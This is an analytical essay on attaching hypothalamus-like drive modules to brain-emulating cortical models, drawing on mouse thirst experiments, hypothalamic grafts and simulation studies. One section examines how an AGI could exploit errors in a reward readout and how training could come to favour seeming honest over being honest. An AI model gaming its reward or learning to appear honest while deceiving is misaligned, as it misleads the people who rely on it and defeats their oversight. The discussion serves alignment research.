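Simultaneous recordings of the cortex and hypothalamus could supply the labels directly, since hypothalamic activity could serve as s. But fear also changes the cortex, so a readout trained on cortical activity from the same moment might learn to detect the effects of fear instead of the sight of a predator. In the hybrid, those effects would appear only after the drive module had reacted, so the readout would miss the predator. If something else triggered the module, its state signal would produce the effects of fear in the cortex. The readout would detect them, and its output could keep the module active with no danger present. Training the readout on cortical activity from just before each reaction would reduce this risk.

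### Locating a concept by hand

Researchers could also search the cortical model for the concept they want and connect the drive module to it themselves. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* compares this with two other ways of labelling concepts for human emotions in an AGI:

- In the biomimetic approach, the AGI has human-like emotions, and its readouts learn from them as a person's would.
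- In the interpretability approach, the AGI learns about emotions by observing people, for example in online videos, and programmers then find and label the resulting concepts.
- In the hand-crafted approach, programmers write the concepts themselves.

Byrnes leans towards interpretability. He suspects the hand-crafted approach is incoherent, because the hard part is relating a concept to sights, sounds and situations, which the system has to learn anyway. He adds that all three approaches would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

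For a hybrid, the main advantage of a manual search is that researchers can choose their tests. To find a feature for "grandmother", they can show the model the grandmother in a garden, then the empty kitchen, then a stranger in the kitchen, without waiting for those cases to occur. In a network like OmniMouse, they could also activate the suspected pattern and see whether the rest of the model behaves as if she were there. But they can test only the alternatives they think of. If every friend in the test images is smiling, they may label a feature for smiles as "friend", much as the readout assigned credit to the kitchen.

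Researchers could combine the two methods by using a readout to narrow the search, then designing tests to separate features that the readout failed to distinguish. This seems safer than relying on either method alone, though someone still has to decide which cases count as friendship.

### When reward depends on a readout

*Reward Function Design* distinguishes "behaviorist" reward functions from interpretability-based ones. Byrnes wants rewards to depend on an agent's thoughts because, he argues, the behaviorist kind leads to scheming. A module that rewards only behaviour gives the same reward to an agent that helps someone out of kindness and to one that is pretending. A readout of the agent's thoughts could distinguish the two, but the agent might then learn to produce the rewarded readout without being kind.

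Suppose the drive module's reward equals the readout's output, w·x, while the weights for the grandmother and kitchen are still 0.5 each. An agent can then get half the full reward by sitting in the empty kitchen. If the innate detector keeps supplying s = 0, the delta rule will correct the mistake. But if the detector always overrode the readout, the agent would never respond to a spider that it had only heard about. In what Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, the brainstem accepts the readout's prediction and uses it as s. The error is then zero and the weights don't change, as *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 5. The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* explains. An agent whose module stayed in this mode could keep getting half the reward in the empty kitchen indefinitely.

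Smaller errors can matter more than this. A third feature might have a mistaken weight of 0.1 but never have risen above 1 in the training examples. It would have distorted the readout's predictions by at most 0.1, so the error could have gone unnoticed. If the agent then finds a situation or a train of thought that drives the feature to 20, it gets a reward of 2, twice what it gets from its grandmother's company. Capping the reward at 1 would remove the extra incentive, but the agent would still get as much reward from the strange thought as from her company. An agent that plans ahead to increase its reward is more likely to find such errors than one that only reacts to what happens.

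More training examples don't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose people reward an agent with approval when it seems honest, and the two features are "I am being honest" and "I seem honest". While the agent both is and seems honest, the weights settle at 0.5 each. If it then tells a convincing lie and people still approve, x = (0, 1) and s = 1, so the delta rule raises the weight on seeming honest. If the agent goes on to mix honest answers with convincing lies, the weights move towards 0 for being honest and 1 for seeming honest. The rule has worked correctly, since seeming honest is what predicts approval. Byrnes similarly says in his *Notes* that coming across as honest is probably easier for an AGI to learn than honesty, because it directly affects how the other person reacts.

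He also describes a dilemma about when to stop training a readout. If training continues, the agent will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. He attributes this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. If training stops, the agent's understanding of the world continues to change, and the readout's old weights gradually lose their original meaning. A feature that once stood for "friend" might come to include anyone who is useful. He finds both options unacceptable and offers no solution. His argument is theoretical, and he has no experiment showing how quickly either problem would appear.

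A builder could avoid the second problem by freezing the cortical model, so that its features keep their meanings. But the hybrid would then be unable to form new ideas, and rewards could not teach the cortical model anything.

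## From drives to cortex: changing activity and changing what is learned

A drive module has to influence the cortical model as well as respond to it. It does this through the state signal m, which changes activity immediately, and the learning signal r, which changes the parameters θ. The two signals are easy to confuse, partly because the same cells supply both in a mouse.

### One set of thirst cells, two signals

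Leib and colleagues (2017), in *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, stimulated mouse neurons that respond to fluid imbalance. The mice drank, and they also learned to do whatever stopped the stimulation, so it acted as negative reinforcement.

*Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, from Neuroscience News, describes another experiment from that year that separates the two effects more clearly. Mice pressed a lever for water faster when experimenters stimulated their thirst cells at a higher frequency. Mice also learned to press a lever that only paused the stimulation. The mice pressing for water already knew what the lever did, so pressing faster needs only a state signal. Learning to press for a pause needs a learning signal, which in a hand-engineered module would be the reward for a fall in drive.

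The builder of a hybrid can separate the effects of m and r by first holding θ fixed. Any change in activity when the module raises thirst must then come from m. If the builder next lets θ change for a day and restores the original activity, thirst level and sensory input, any difference in the activity that follows is due to r.

Drives differ in whether their signals affect behavior after stimulation ends. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), mice licked about 508 times when experimenters stimulated their thirst cells with water available, compared with 3 times in controls. Stimulating the thirst cells for an hour before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking, but stimulating hunger cells before food arrived increased later feeding. The thirst signal can therefore follow the current drive level, while a hunger signal needs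 an extra variable that persists after the hunger cells become inactive.

Researchers know less about how the state signal leads to the learning signal. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), a review, traces thirst from the blood to several hypothalamic regions but says that it is still difficult to give an overall account of how thirst affects behaviour. That account would have to explain how thirst makes water rewarding and how the water then produces a dopamine signal. Until someone works this out, even an emulated thirst module would probably need a hand-written rule for reward.

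### Why adding a number to a layer is not enough

The simplest way to send a state signal is to add the same number to every unit in one layer of the predictor. A neuromodulator can do several other things. Consider a neuron with the firing rate

rate = g(I − b)

when its input I is above the threshold b, and zero otherwise. Here g is the gain, or how steeply the rate rises with input. If g and b are both 1, inputs of 2 and 4 produce rates of 1 and 3. Adding 1 to the input raises the rates to 2 and 4. Lowering the threshold by 1, which makes the cell more excitable, has the same effect. Doubling the gain gives 2 and 6. The added number therefore matches the gain change for the weak input but not for the strong one.

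A neuromodulator can also change plasticity, which is how readily connections change with experience. If it doubles a learning rate, both firing rates may stay the same at first, and the effect will appear only after the animal has learned something. Adding a number to the activity changes the firing rates immediately but doesn't change the learning rate.

Cells also differ in how they respond. Dopamine makes some neurons more excitable and others less so, depending on their receptors, and thirst has similarly mixed effects across the brain. In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. The mice could lick for water after one odour but got nothing after another, and they continued until sated. About 35% of the neurons changed their baseline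 firing with satiety, with 3,811 firing more in sated mice and 4,584 firing less. Adding a single number to every cell would have pushed both groups in the same direction.

In thirsty mice, the water odour set off activity that reached every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds and often persisted, while in sated mice it produced only a brief response. A decoder could still tell the two odours apart well from activity in the sated mice's olfactory regions, but hardly at all from activity in much of the rest of the brain. To reproduce this, a state signal would need to weaken the response in some regions and leave it mostly intact in others.

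A predictor could learn all of this from a single thirst input, because its later layers can turn one number into different effects on different cells. But it would have to train on recordings in which that number varied. If the input is added only after training, the predictor won't have learned to use it.

### Counting thirst twice

Adding a thirst signal to a finished predictor has another problem, which is that the predictor may already contain thirst. Let x be the activity of a group of cortical neurons and d the mouse's thirst, and suppose

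x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d

If the mouse has d = 1 in every recorded session, its activity settles at 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A modeller who doesn't know about thirst fits x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + c and finds c = 1. The fitted model's predictions are excellent, and it includes the effect of thirst as the constant c.

The builder then attaches a drive module, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1 + d. When the module signals thirst (d = 1), activity settles at 4, twice the level in any thirsty mouse. When it signals satiety (d = 0), activity settles at 2, the same level as in a thirsty mouse, whereas activity in a real sated mouse would settle at 0.

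One might hope to avoid this by using recordings in which the mice gradually become sated. But if nobody measures the thirst, the result can be worse. Suppose that half the data come from long stretches with d = 1 and half from long stretches with d = 0. Activity hovers around 2 in one half and around 0 in the other, with random fluctuations of variance 0.25 in both. The best linear fit without d is then

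x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1

because high activity at one moment usually means high activity at the next. The persistence belongs to the thirst, but the predictor attributes it to the cortex. With the module attached, activity settles at 11 when d = 1 and at 1 when d = 0.

*BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for modelling neural activity and behaviour together, warns of this error: a model that ignores external inputs can mistake the dynamics of those inputs for the brain's own. BRAID therefore takes measured inputs as part of its data. In the thirst example, a modeller who measured d could fit

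x(t+1) = ax(t) + kd + c

and would recover a = 0.5, k = 1 and c = 0 from the sessions with varied thirst. The sessions with constant thirst would not be enough even with d measured, because they determine only the sum c + k. The values k = 0 and c = 1 would fit perfectly, and so would k = 5 and c = −4.

### Recording across different levels of thirst

Training on more varied situations does not substitute for varying the drive. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, tested this on simulated systems with two stable states. They trained networks on 60 systems, froze the shared weights, and adjusted three numbers to fit each of 20 new systems. One network trained on varied inputs, but only on states that the systems visited when left alone. Another trained on the wider range of states that the inputs had produced,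 but with the inputs set to zero. With two measurements from each new system, the average error in predicting how inputs would affect it was 1.61 for the first network and 3.12 for the second.

Real recordings would be much harder to use, because García Alanis and colleagues gave their networks the exact state and rate of change of each system, with no measurement noise and no unrecorded variables. The benefit of training on other systems also disappeared with more data. Once it had eight measurements, a simple model with the correct equation, fitted to each new system alone, was more accurate. Nobody knows the correct equation for thirst, so training on recordings from many mice would probably help more than training on other systems did in this simulation.

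The recordings should also cover the full range of thirst that the hybrid will simulate. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which interventions can reveal a system's dynamics. Its guarantee for predicting responses to stimulation covers only the range of inputs in the data. Recordings from mildly thirsty mice would not establish how the cortex behaves in a severely dehydrated mouse.

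Thirst must also vary separately from everything else that changes during a session. A mouse that starts thirsty and drinks for an hour ends up sated, but it is also tired and has a full stomach, and the electrodes may have moved. If every session follows this course, the fit can't separate the effect of thirst from the effects of these other changes. A laboratory could start some sessions with sated mice, use salt to make mice thirsty in others, or stimulate the thirst cells late in a session.

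### Inferring inputs that nobody recorded

Most existing recordings don't include a measurement of thirst, so it would be convenient to infer thirst from the cortical activity. *LFADS* (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems, 2016) introduced a method for inferring unrecorded inputs. A network learns fixed rules that generate the recorded activity from a starting state. Where those rules can't produce the activity that came next, the method estimates an outside input that would account for the difference.

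For the thirst example, the estimated input would be roughly

û(t) = x(t+1) − (0.5x(t) + 1)

if the network had learned a constant of 1 from thirsty mice. While the mouse stays thirsty, û is 0. When the mouse becomes sated, û falls to −1, so the method would report that a satiety signal had arrived and not that thirst had ended. Both descriptions predict the same activity, but a drive module that sends 1 for thirst and 0 for satiety would be wrong at both levels. The builder would have to measure the thirst in at least some sessions to find the true zero.

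The estimate also depends on the modeller's settings. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) describes "essential ambiguities" about whether an input or the internal dynamics caused a change in activity. LFADS penalises large inferred inputs, and a heavier penalty makes more of the activity appear to come from the cortex itself rather than from outside.

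Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, provide simulated datasets with known inputs so that modellers can detect such mistakes. One dataset comes from a memory circuit that receives brief pulses and must hold the sign of the latest one. A model might reproduce the circuit's activity by inferring an input that lasts as long as the memory does. The model's circuit would then have no memory of its own, but it would predict the activity just as well. Versteeg and colleagues call this dynamical misattribution.

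They also point out that models with features the real system lacks often reconstruct activity better than models without them. A builder who chooses a model only by its prediction score could therefore end up with a worse account of the cortex.

The ambiguity occurs in real data too. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024) fitted several models to recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a context-dependent task. The models could explain the data whether context changed the inputs, the internal dynamics, or both. The paper suggests that disturbing the activity or the inputs could distinguish between these possibilities.

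Unrecorded neurons add to the confusion even if the modeller knows the input perfectly. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that both add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, like the one Nair and colleagues proposed for aggression. The other was a chain in which each pattern of activity triggers the next, so a signal persists only until it reaches the end. Qian and colleagues then fitted standard models to 5% of the neurons from each circuit.

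The fits were excellent, but both models looked like line attractors. Nair and colleagues had used a score that compares the slowest time constant in a fitted model, τ₁, with the next slowest, τ₂:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

A score above 1 counted as evidence of a line attractor. The model fitted to the chain scored above 6, so its slowest time constant was more than 64 times as long as the next. The model had too few neurons to build a long chain, so it could reproduce the memory only through self-sustaining activity. A predictor with the same fault might remain in a thirst state long after the drive module had stopped sending a thirst signal. Vinograd and colleagues' stimulation experiments are therefore more convincing than a high score.

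Knowing which regions connect to one another can help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain in which one group of cells depended on input from another. An unconstrained model made little use of that input and had the receiving cells drive one another instead. A model given a map of the possible connections between the groups, without their strengths, recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition. A map of the fibres from the hypothalamus to the cortex might be similarly useful to a hybrid's builders, even without synaptic strengths.

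### Making a sated brain thirsty

Allen and colleagues also ran an experiment that could separate thirst from the other changes in a session. In seven mice, they added light sensitivity to thirst-sensing cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus. After each mouse had drunk its fill and stopped licking, they stimulated these cells with light for a block of trials. During stimulation, the mice licked after 94% of the water odours, close to the 97% when they were naturally thirsty, and they stopped again when the light was turned off.

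Allen and colleagues treated activity in the rest of the brain as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. They found the direction in this space that best separated thirsty from sated mice in the second or so before an odour, and called it the State mode. Stimulation pushed the activity back along this direction to about where it had been late in the session, just before the mice became sated. It raised firing in 67% of the neurons that had fired less as the mice became sated, and lowered it in 71% of those that had fired more.

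This suggests that the state signal for thirst could be quite simple. A builder might use

m = h·v

where h is the thirst level and v is a fixed list of positive and negative numbers, one for each cortical neuron. The builder could estimate v by subtracting the average activity of sated mice from that of thirsty mice. Varying h would then move the cortical model back and forth along something like the State mode.

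It is less obvious how such a push could change the response to an odour. The State mode was at 82 degrees to the direction that best separated the two odours. A push of size 1 along the State mode therefore moves activity by only cos 82°, or about 0.14, along the odour direction. Allen and colleagues suggest that thirst works by setting the starting point from which the brain responds. A simplified version of García Alanis and colleagues' equation shows how this could happen:

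dx/dt = x − x³ + h + u

Here u is the odour's effect. With h and u both at 0, activity can rest near −1, which might stand for doing nothing, or near 1, which might stand for licking. The lower resting state disappears if h + u exceeds about 0.385. An odour with u = 0.3 therefore leaves a sated animal where it is. If h is 0.2, the total is 0.5, and the same odour moves the animal to licking if it lasts long enough. The thirst signal is simply added to the odour's effect, but the system's dynamics make it a gate that controls whether the odour can trigger licking.

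For a hybrid, this works only if the predictor has learned the barrier between doing nothing and licking. Recordings of sated mice that never approach the barrier provide little information about its height. The double-counting problem also remains, so v and the predictor should come from the same recordings, with thirst measured throughout.

The simplicity may also come partly from the light reaching cells in an intact brain, whose own pathways turned a crude stimulus into a detailed pattern. Allen and colleagues mention that these pathways may include neuromodulators. A hybrid has no such pathways unless its builder adds them or substitutes something like v.

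The artificial thirst also did not reach every cortical region. A decoder trained to distinguish thirsty from sated mice classified activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to represent the value of outcomes, as thirsty, but still classified activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex as sated. Allen and colleagues suggest that the latter two regions may receive signals from the gut or keep track of recent drinking. If so, the state signal needs at least one more component. These regional differences are uncertain, though, because the stimulation data include only two recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex and one from the retrosplenial cortex.

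The experiment also does not show whether other needs have their own directions. The State mode might represent thirst in particular or a more general arousal that hunger also produces. If hunger and thirst share a direction, a hybrid that received only this signal could detect a need but could not distinguish a need for water from a need for food.

### Keeping the predictor frozen

A state signal can make the hybrid respond like a thirsty mouse, but the hybrid needs a learning signal to learn that the water has moved. The builder has to decide what that signal will change.

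The most cautious design leaves the predictor's parameters unchanged and uses reward to train a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions from the predictor's activity and the thirst level. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a fall in drive can serve as the reward in any standard learning algorithm, so training the policy poses no special difficulty.

With this design, θ stays fixed, so given the same starting activity, sensory input and state signal, the predictor will produce the same activity after training with rewards as it did before. But the policy may still take the simulated mouse to places that no recorded mouse visited, where the predictor is less reliable.

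A frozen predictor also becomes out of date as the animal learns. When a mouse learns that an odour means water, its cortex changes, but in the hybrid only the policy changes. After enough training, the part of the system that makes decisions may reflect very little of the recorded brain.

The learning signal can also repeat learning that the recordings already reflect. Suppose the recorded mice had already learned to expect water after an odour, so that the water would produce a prediction error δ of about 0. If the hybrid calculates δ with a new value estimate that starts at 0, a reward of 1 produces an error of 1, as though the water were a complete surprise. The policy needs this error because it has learned nothing yet. But if the same error also changed the predictor, it would train the cortical model on something the mice had learned before the recordings. A builder who plans to train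 the predictor should therefore fit the value estimate to the recordings first.

### Training the predictor on reward

The reward could instead change θ directly, so that the cortical model itself learns. An ordinary reward doesn't penalise the model for becoming less like a brain, so it doesn't limit how far θ can move from the values that fit the recordings. Suppose θ is a single parameter that fits the recordings best at 2 but earns the most reward at 10. Training on reward alone will move it to 10, however badly the model then predicts cortical activity.

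The plan by Park and colleagues to optimise for the recordings and the behaviour together would restrain the model, as would their optional limit on how far its behaviour can stray from the recorded kind. In the example, the joint optimisation would mean choosing θ to make

−(θ − 10)² − λ(θ − 2)²

as large as possible, where λ is the weight on the recordings. The best value is (10 + 2λ)/(1 + λ), which is 6 if λ is 1 and 4 if λ is 3. The builder can therefore limit the drift, at the cost of some reward.

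In a model with millions of parameters, the limit is much looser than this suggests. The penalty applies only to activity in the recorded situations, so the model could keep predicting that activity well while changing freely in all other situations. For example, a model of the visual cortex might still match responses to films but behave quite differently from the original when its simulated mouse is thirsty.

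The smallest drift is not always the best. If a real mouse's cortex moved from 2 to 5 as it learned the same task, a hybrid that stayed at 2 would be less faithful than one that moved to 5. A laboratory would have to record mice before, during and after learning to find out where the hybrid should end up.

A more restrictive option builds on work by Vermani and colleagues, described by Park and colleagues, that represents each recording as a point in a two-dimensional space. Each point specifies a different set of neural dynamics. A builder could let reward change only the two coordinates and keep them within the region the recordings cover. The model would then stay close to dynamics that some animal had shown, but it could learn very little by adjusting only two numbers.

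### Inferring the brain's own learning rule

The builder could also try to copy how the cortex learns. A plasticity rule specifies how a connection changes. One common form is

Δw = η · δ · pre · post

Here w is the strength of a connection, pre and post are the activity of the cells on either side of it, δ is the learning signal, and η is the learning rate. A laboratory would record many neurons as an animal learned, then look for the rule that best explained the changes.

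Under such a rule, a connection stays the same if either cell is silent, and the learning signal can't directly set the weights to whatever earns the most reward. If the rule is right, the hybrid may still become very different from the brain it was fitted to, but it would change in a way that the animal's own cortex might have.

Small errors in the rule can add up, however. Suppose a connection's true rule is w ← w + 0.1(1 − w), which levels off at 1. When w is near 0, this is almost the same as w ← w + 0.1. After five trials from 0, the true rule gives 0.41 and the simpler one gives 0.5, and noisy recordings might not distinguish them. After 50 trials, the true rule gives 0.99 and the simpler one gives 5. A rule fitted to a short experiment on a real brain could therefore make connections grow without limit over a long simulated life.

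The predictor would also need connections that the rule could change, and Wang and colleagues' model has none that correspond to synapses. Park and colleagues suggest training a smaller, more structured network to match a large predictor, then adding constraints from anatomy and cell types. If the smaller network's units stood for neurons and its weights for connections, a builder could add a plasticity rule to it. But the weights would still be estimates from partial recordings, so even a correct rule could strengthen a connection that the mouse doesn't have.

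## What tissue grafts and mixed simulations show, and how a hybrid could be tested

Biologists have removed the cortex from animals and found that their drives kept working. They have also transplanted parts of the hypothalamus from one animal to another. Nobody has attached a drive module to a cortical predictor, but these experiments give some idea of how separable a drive is and how much wiring it needs in a new host.

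### Drives without a cortex

*Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy* (1976) describes cats whose cortex was surgically removed on both sides soon after birth. As they grew up, they ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately. The females mated and looked after their young. The cats could use sight and touch to deal with the space around them, and two of them learned a visual discrimination in a T-shaped maze.

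Rat pups that lose the cortex suckle normally and grow into healthy adults, and males without a cortex can still mate. Rats that lose it as adults are hard to keep healthy for the first few weeks, but a wide range of tests has found no significant difference between them and rats that lost it in infancy.

This is good evidence for one assumption behind the hybrid, since an animal can evidently get hungry, thirsty and maternal without a cortex. But it also exposes a gap in the four-part design, where the drive module affects behaviour only through the cortical model. In these cats, deeper parts of the brain must have controlled eating and drinking on their own, so a builder who wants lifelike drinking may need a direct path from the drive module to the simulated body. The maze result is harder to interpret because the surgery targeted the cortex and may have left the striatum to do the learning.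 Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the learning subsystem.

### A clock moved between hamsters

The suprachiasmatic nucleus is a small part of the hypothalamus that keeps the body's daily time. It controls when a hamster is active, though it isn't a drive in the way that thirst is. In constant darkness, where no daylight resets the clock, an ordinary hamster repeats its cycle of running and resting about every 24 hours. With one copy of a mutation called tau, the cycle takes about 22 hours, and with two copies, about 20. If the donor and recipient of a transplant have different periods, researchers can therefore tell whose clock the recipient is using by recording when it runs on its wheel.

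Lehman, Silver and colleagues (1987), in *Circadian rhythmicity restored by neural transplant*, abolished the daily rhythm of adult hamsters by destroying the suprachiasmatic nucleus, then restored the rhythm by implanting the same tissue from fetuses. This alone doesn't prove that the graft was keeping time, because the fetal tissue might have helped a surviving part of the host's own clock to recover. Ralph, Foster and colleagues (1990), in *Transplanted suprachiasmatic nucleus determines circadian period*, ruled out this explanation by grafting between hamsters with different periods. The restored rhythm always had the donor's period, regardless of the direction of the transplant.

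*Suprachiasmatic regulation of circadian rhythms of gene expression in hamster peripheral organs* (Guo, Brewer and colleagues, 2006) reports grafts from normal donors into mutant hamsters. The hosts had one copy of the tau mutation, and their daily rhythm had an average period of 22.20 hours. The researchers destroyed each host's clock with an electric current and watched for at least three weeks to confirm that the rhythm had gone. They then gave 24 of the animals clock tissue from normal fetuses. In the 21 measured afterwards, the period averaged 24.06 hours. Another 22 hamsters received fetal cortex instead, and their rhythm did not return.

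So a transplanted circuit can keep its settings but may lose its current state. In *Control of Circadian Behavior by Transplanted Suprachiasmatic Nuclei*, Menaker (1994) reports that his group also tried and failed to transplant the phase of the donor's clock, meaning the time it showed. The phases of grafts from the same litter did cluster. Menaker suggests that the fetal clocks were already running and that something in the procedure shifted them. Similarly, someone who copied the rules of a thirst circuit would still have to decide how thirsty the simulated animal is at the start.

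In *Temporal chimeras produced by hypothalamic transplants*, Vogelbaum and Menaker (1992) damaged only part of the clock in normal hamsters and added tissue from donors with a 20-hour period. The animals' activity then showed both rhythms. Clocks with periods of 24 and 20 hours line up every 120 hours and are opposed 60 hours later, so the same animal's activity could look well organised one day and confused a few days later. Attaching a thirst module to a predictor that already contains thirst would similarly combine two thirst signals that could conflict.

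Grafts between species are less predictable. Fetal mouse tissue gave hamsters the period of the donor's strain, but fetal rat tissue produced a period shorter than that of either species. Attaching a human drive module to a predictor trained on mice would probably give similarly unexpected results.

### What the clock had to connect to

The graft did not need nerve fibres to control when the hamster ran. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which clock tissue restored the rhythm from inside a capsule that blocked nerve connections with the host. The clock must therefore have released a chemical that the rest of the brain could detect.

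Grafts without a capsule grow some fibres into the host. *How do fetal grafts of the suprachiasmatic nucleus communicate* reports that a tracing dye showed relatively few fibres, extending only a short way, and that a different label, used on grafts from another species, showed more fibres extending further. It was not clear whether the fibres came from the clock cells or had any effect.

The chemical signal was not enough to restore everything the clock normally controls. In *Effects of Suprachiasmatic Transplants on Circadian Rhythms of Neuroendocrine Function* (1999), Meyer-Bernstein, Jetton and colleagues tested hamsters whose running rhythm had returned after a graft. Female hamsters given oestrogen normally have a surge at a particular time of day in luteinising hormone, which triggers ovulation. The surge occurred in 10 of 12 females with intact brains and in none of 9 with grafts.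 Intact males had a clear daily rhythm in cortisol, but grafted males had none. Meyer-Bernstein and colleagues suggest that hormone rhythms may need different or more extensive outputs than a fetal graft establishes.

Guo and colleagues found the same unevenness in the rest of the body, where many organs have their own clock genes. After a graft, these genes regained their rhythm in the liver and kidney at about the normal times. In skeletal muscle the rhythm returned with altered timing, and in the heart, spleen and adrenal medulla it did not return.

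A researcher who watched only the running wheel would have called the transplant a complete success. A hybrid's builder could make the same mistake. If the hybrid drinks at the right times, the state signal probably works, but the learning signal might be broken, or thirst might not reach some part of the cortical model even though it reaches the matching part of a mouse's cortex.

### A missing sensor restored in obese mice

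Neurons in the hypothalamus detect leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, and reduce hunger when leptin is plentiful. Mice of the db/db strain lack the leptin receptor and become severely obese. In *Transplanted hypothalamic neurons restore leptin signaling and ameliorate obesity in db/db mice* (2011), Czupryn, Zhou and colleagues injected immature neurons from normal embryos into the hypothalamus of db/db mice less than a week old.

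According to the Nencki Institute's *Transplanted cells repair the brain-in obese mice*, the team grafted cells in injections of about 300 nanolitres, each containing only several thousand cells. They used ultrasound to guide the pipette to a target 200 to 400 micrometres long. At least twenty weeks later, almost half of the cells had become neurons. These included all four main types that process leptin, and they had formed working synapses with the host's neurons in both directions.

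Treated mice weighed about 30% less than their untreated siblings, according to Harvard Medical School's *Rebuilding the Brain's Circuitry*. The Nencki Institute says the treated mice's weight resembled normal weight, which seems too generous. It also says untreated mice weigh up to twice as much as healthy ones, and a mouse 30% below double the healthy weight is still 40% overweight. Czupryn and colleagues themselves claim only a partial recovery of the response to leptin.

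Jeffrey Flier, one of the senior researchers, remarked that the new neurons had connected less precisely than one might expect. He compared them to antennas that picked up the leptin signal. That role probably explains why so few cells had such a large effect. A db/db mouse already has hunger and the circuits that make it look for food and eat. It lacks one measurement of the body's condition, which the graft supplied. In the hybrid's terms, Czupryn and colleagues restored part of b, the input from the body, to an existing drive module. The experiment is therefore encouraging for adding a sensor to a working drive, but it is much weaker evidence about giving drives to a model that has none.

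### Why a frozen model is a harder host

The mice were also still developing, so their brains could have adjusted to the graft. Suppose a mouse needs a satiety signal of 1 to stop eating, and the graft supplies only s = 0.2. The host multiplies this by a gain g that starts at 1, so the signal is too weak and the mouse overeats. If the body provides some indication of the error, the host could correct the gain with the delta rule:

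g ← g + α(1 − g·s)s

The gain would approach 5, and the weak graft would then work as well as a strong one. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in the grafted mice. But a frozen predictor can't adjust its gain, so its builder has to set the correct signal strength.

The clock grafts show that a host doesn't always have to be young. A chemical was enough to restore the running rhythm of adult hamsters, presumably because their brains already contained cells that respond to it. A frozen predictor has an equivalent of those cells only if it was trained with a state signal as an input. If it was, a slow, general signal such as the level of thirst might be fairly easy to attach. A signal that has to reach particular cells at particular moments would be more like the hormone rhythms, which the grafts did not restore.

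The frozen model can't adapt to the drive module, but a builder can put a converter between them. The converter can follow fixed rules or be a network that learns.

### Converting signals by rule

Computational neuroscientists already need fixed converters when they simulate part of a brain in more detail than the rest. To study deep brain stimulation, for example, some have placed a model of individual neurons in the basal ganglia (a group of deep structures that includes the striatum) inside a coarser model of the whole brain. The detailed part works with spikes, while the coarse part has only an average firing rate for each region.

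To go from spikes to a rate, the converter can count the spikes n that N neurons produce in a short window Δt:

rate = n / (N·Δt)

If 100 neurons produce 50 spikes in 0.1 seconds, the average rate is 5 spikes per second per neuron. In the other direction, the converter can generate random spikes with the same average rate as a coarse region and send them to the detailed neurons as input.

The choice of window length is a compromise between delay and noise. With a 0.1-second window, the coarse model's information is up to 0.1 seconds out of date. A 1-millisecond window would shorten the delay but be very noisy, because 100 neurons firing independently at 5 spikes per second each would produce at least one spike in only about 39% of such windows.

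Averaging also discards the pattern of the spikes. The 50 spikes could come from 50 neurons that fire once each or from 5 neurons that fire 10 times each, and the rate is 5 either way. In Rossoni and colleagues' model of the oxytocin cells, only closely spaced spikes make a cell release oxytocin from its dendrites, so only the 5 neurons that fire repeatedly would release it. An emulated drive module that exchanged only average rates with a cortical model could lose the spike pattern that made it work.

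To join a drive module to a model like Wang and colleagues', the builder would first have to estimate firing rates from the model's predicted calcium signals, which follow a neuron's spikes slowly and indirectly. The builder can inspect all of these rules, but if the converter is a trained network, it may hide a much bigger problem.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a simulation of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a simulation of a fruit fly's body. They deliberately built a brain model that made no biological sense and trained it to move like a real animal.

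The worm part came from the animal's connectome, the map of its 302 neurons and the synapses between them. Brunton and colleagues set each connection's strength from the number of synapses and used the sending neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited the receiving neuron. The fly part was an existing physical model with 42 motors to turn the joints of its six legs. Its 148 sensor readings gave the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles were changing.

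Brunton and colleagues mixed the readings from the fly's sensors at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without distinguishing neurons that detect touch from ones that detect chemicals. They did not train this mixture or the worm's connections.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the output side, a network called the motor decoder that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the joint movements of real walking flies.

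The model walked much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. The simulated worm neurons were active in regular cycles because sensors reported the leg movements back to them at every step. One could easily mistake these cycles for a rhythm that the worm's brain was producing to drive the legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model.

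A much simpler case shows how a decoder can hide a brain's errors. Suppose the correct movement is always 2s, where s is the sensor reading. If a real fly's brain turned s into activity of 4s, a decoder would learn to multiply by 0.5 to get the correct movement. If a substitute brain turned s into −10s, the decoder would learn to multiply by −0.2, and the movement would be the same. No recording of the movement could distinguish the two brains, but interfering with their activity could. Adding 1 to the activity would change the movement by 0.5 with the first brain and by −0.2 with the second.

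Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome without any loss, since all the learning took place in the decoder. This is plausible, but they don't report testing it. They add that training the worm's own connections would have made the problem worse, because the model would have had even more ways to compensate.

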